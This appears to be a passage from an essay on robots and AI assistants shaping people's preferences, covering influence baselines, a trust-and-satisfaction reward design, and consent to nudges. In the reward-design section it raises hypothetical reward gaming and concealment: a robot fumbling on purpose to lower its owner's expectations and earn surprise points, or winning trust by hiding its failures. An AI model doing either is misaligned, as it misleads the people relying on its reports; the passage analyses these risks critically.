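For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline, so a robot would be allowed to influence a child about as much as a good teacher would. But the limit applies to distance from the baseline in either direction, so a robot could also break it by having no influence. If a human tutor would have raised a child's interest in mathematics by 20 points, a robot tutor that leaves it unchanged is 20 points from the baseline. Parents might well want to know about that, but few would call it too much influence.

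### The case for shaping people

Some robots are useful only if they change people. Someone recovering from a stroke may prefer to use their good arm, and a robot that served this preference would do the weak arm's work for them, even though they may need that exercise to recover.

Teachers, doctors and parents change what people want all the time. Kanwal and Tran cite moral education and anti-smoking campaigns as examples of deliberate shaping that most societies accept. Their earlier research found that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken ideas of how learning works, and that correcting those ideas changes the preferences. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because it treats the harmful course as the safe one.

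Good teamwork may need some shaping as well. HERB guided people to a plan with a better view of the door, and the table-clearing robot failed on purpose to teach people its limits. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, turn this into a general design aim. Their robot has two rewards:

R = ⟨ r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a) ⟩

Here e is the visible state of the task, a is the robot's action, and p is the person's state of mind, including their trust and expectations. The robot has to infer p. A robot that notices falling trust might work more slowly for a while to rebuild it, giving up some of the task reward.

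Tsoi and colleagues, like Sagheb and colleagues in their work on driving, argue that modelling this influence is better than ignoring it. Designers can then add safeguards, such as a limit on how fast the robot may change someone's trust. Tsoi and colleagues also recognise that a robot able to influence people for good can manipulate them by the same means.

Their evidence is preliminary. Students took turns steering a four-legged Spot robot, either competently or incompetently as instructed, while others watched. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The operators' own ratings correlated at 0.78, but the operators knew their instructions. People can evidently tell good driving from bad. However, the robot wasn't choosing its actions to shape anyone's opinion, and the study didn't measure whether the change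 in opinion benefited people.

A lot depends on what r_sat rewards. Tsoi and colleagues suggest high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprise, depending on the task. Suppose a robot finishes 8 out of 10 jobs each day and earns a point for each job beyond what its owner expected. If the owner expects 8, the robot earns nothing. If it does badly in the first week and the owner comes to expect only 5, it then earns 3 points a day. High trust is also a risky target, because a robot could earn it by hiding its failures.

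It is safer to deduct a point from the robot for each job by which the owner's expectation is wrong. The robot then loses 3 points a day by fumbling. But the task reward has to be large enough that the robot doesn't do only 5 jobs to match the owner's expectation.

### Consent before, during and after

An obvious reply to worries about shaping is that people can agree to it. A patient who signs up for rehabilitation knows the goal and can stop coming. Consent also distinguishes the exercise app from Bob's case, which the scores could not do. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, but the woman may have asked the app last Sunday, when she was rested, to nudge her when she is tired.

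A person's approval after being influenced is a weaker justification for the influence. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people consider themselves better off afterwards. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would pass that test, because he would approve once he had become one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's stricter version requires people to approve both before and after. That protects Bob and allows an assistant to help Taylor out of indecision. But it rules out the nudge to exercise if "before" means when the woman is tired, so somebody has to decide which earlier moment counts.

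Even clear consent can conflict with a later wish. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant gives in at once, her first request was pointless, but if it never gives in, she has lost control of it. She could agree with it beforehand that cancelling takes a day's notice, so that she could still change her mind but not on a momentary craving.

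Someone who agrees to a goal also hasn't agreed to every method of reaching it. A patient who wants help using a weak arm hasn't agreed to let a robot lie about how hard the exercises are. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate rule that a system should not act in ways expected to increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. Under this rule, a robot may show a real limit by failing to lift a heavy bottle, but it may not fake the failure.

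Consent can't justify influencing people who never had a choice, such as the drivers next to a robot car that is trying to slow them down. Influencing them needs some other justification, such as a speed limit that applies to everyone, and there is more reason to keep the influence small.

Derek is different because he might well ask his assistant to make him write. The assistant could reasonably agree, even if it suspected he wouldn't enjoy the life, and stop when he asked it to. In the model, his longing would then return and he would ask again, as if he had never tried. A real Derek would presumably remember what it was like, and if he didn't, the assistant could remind him before he started again.
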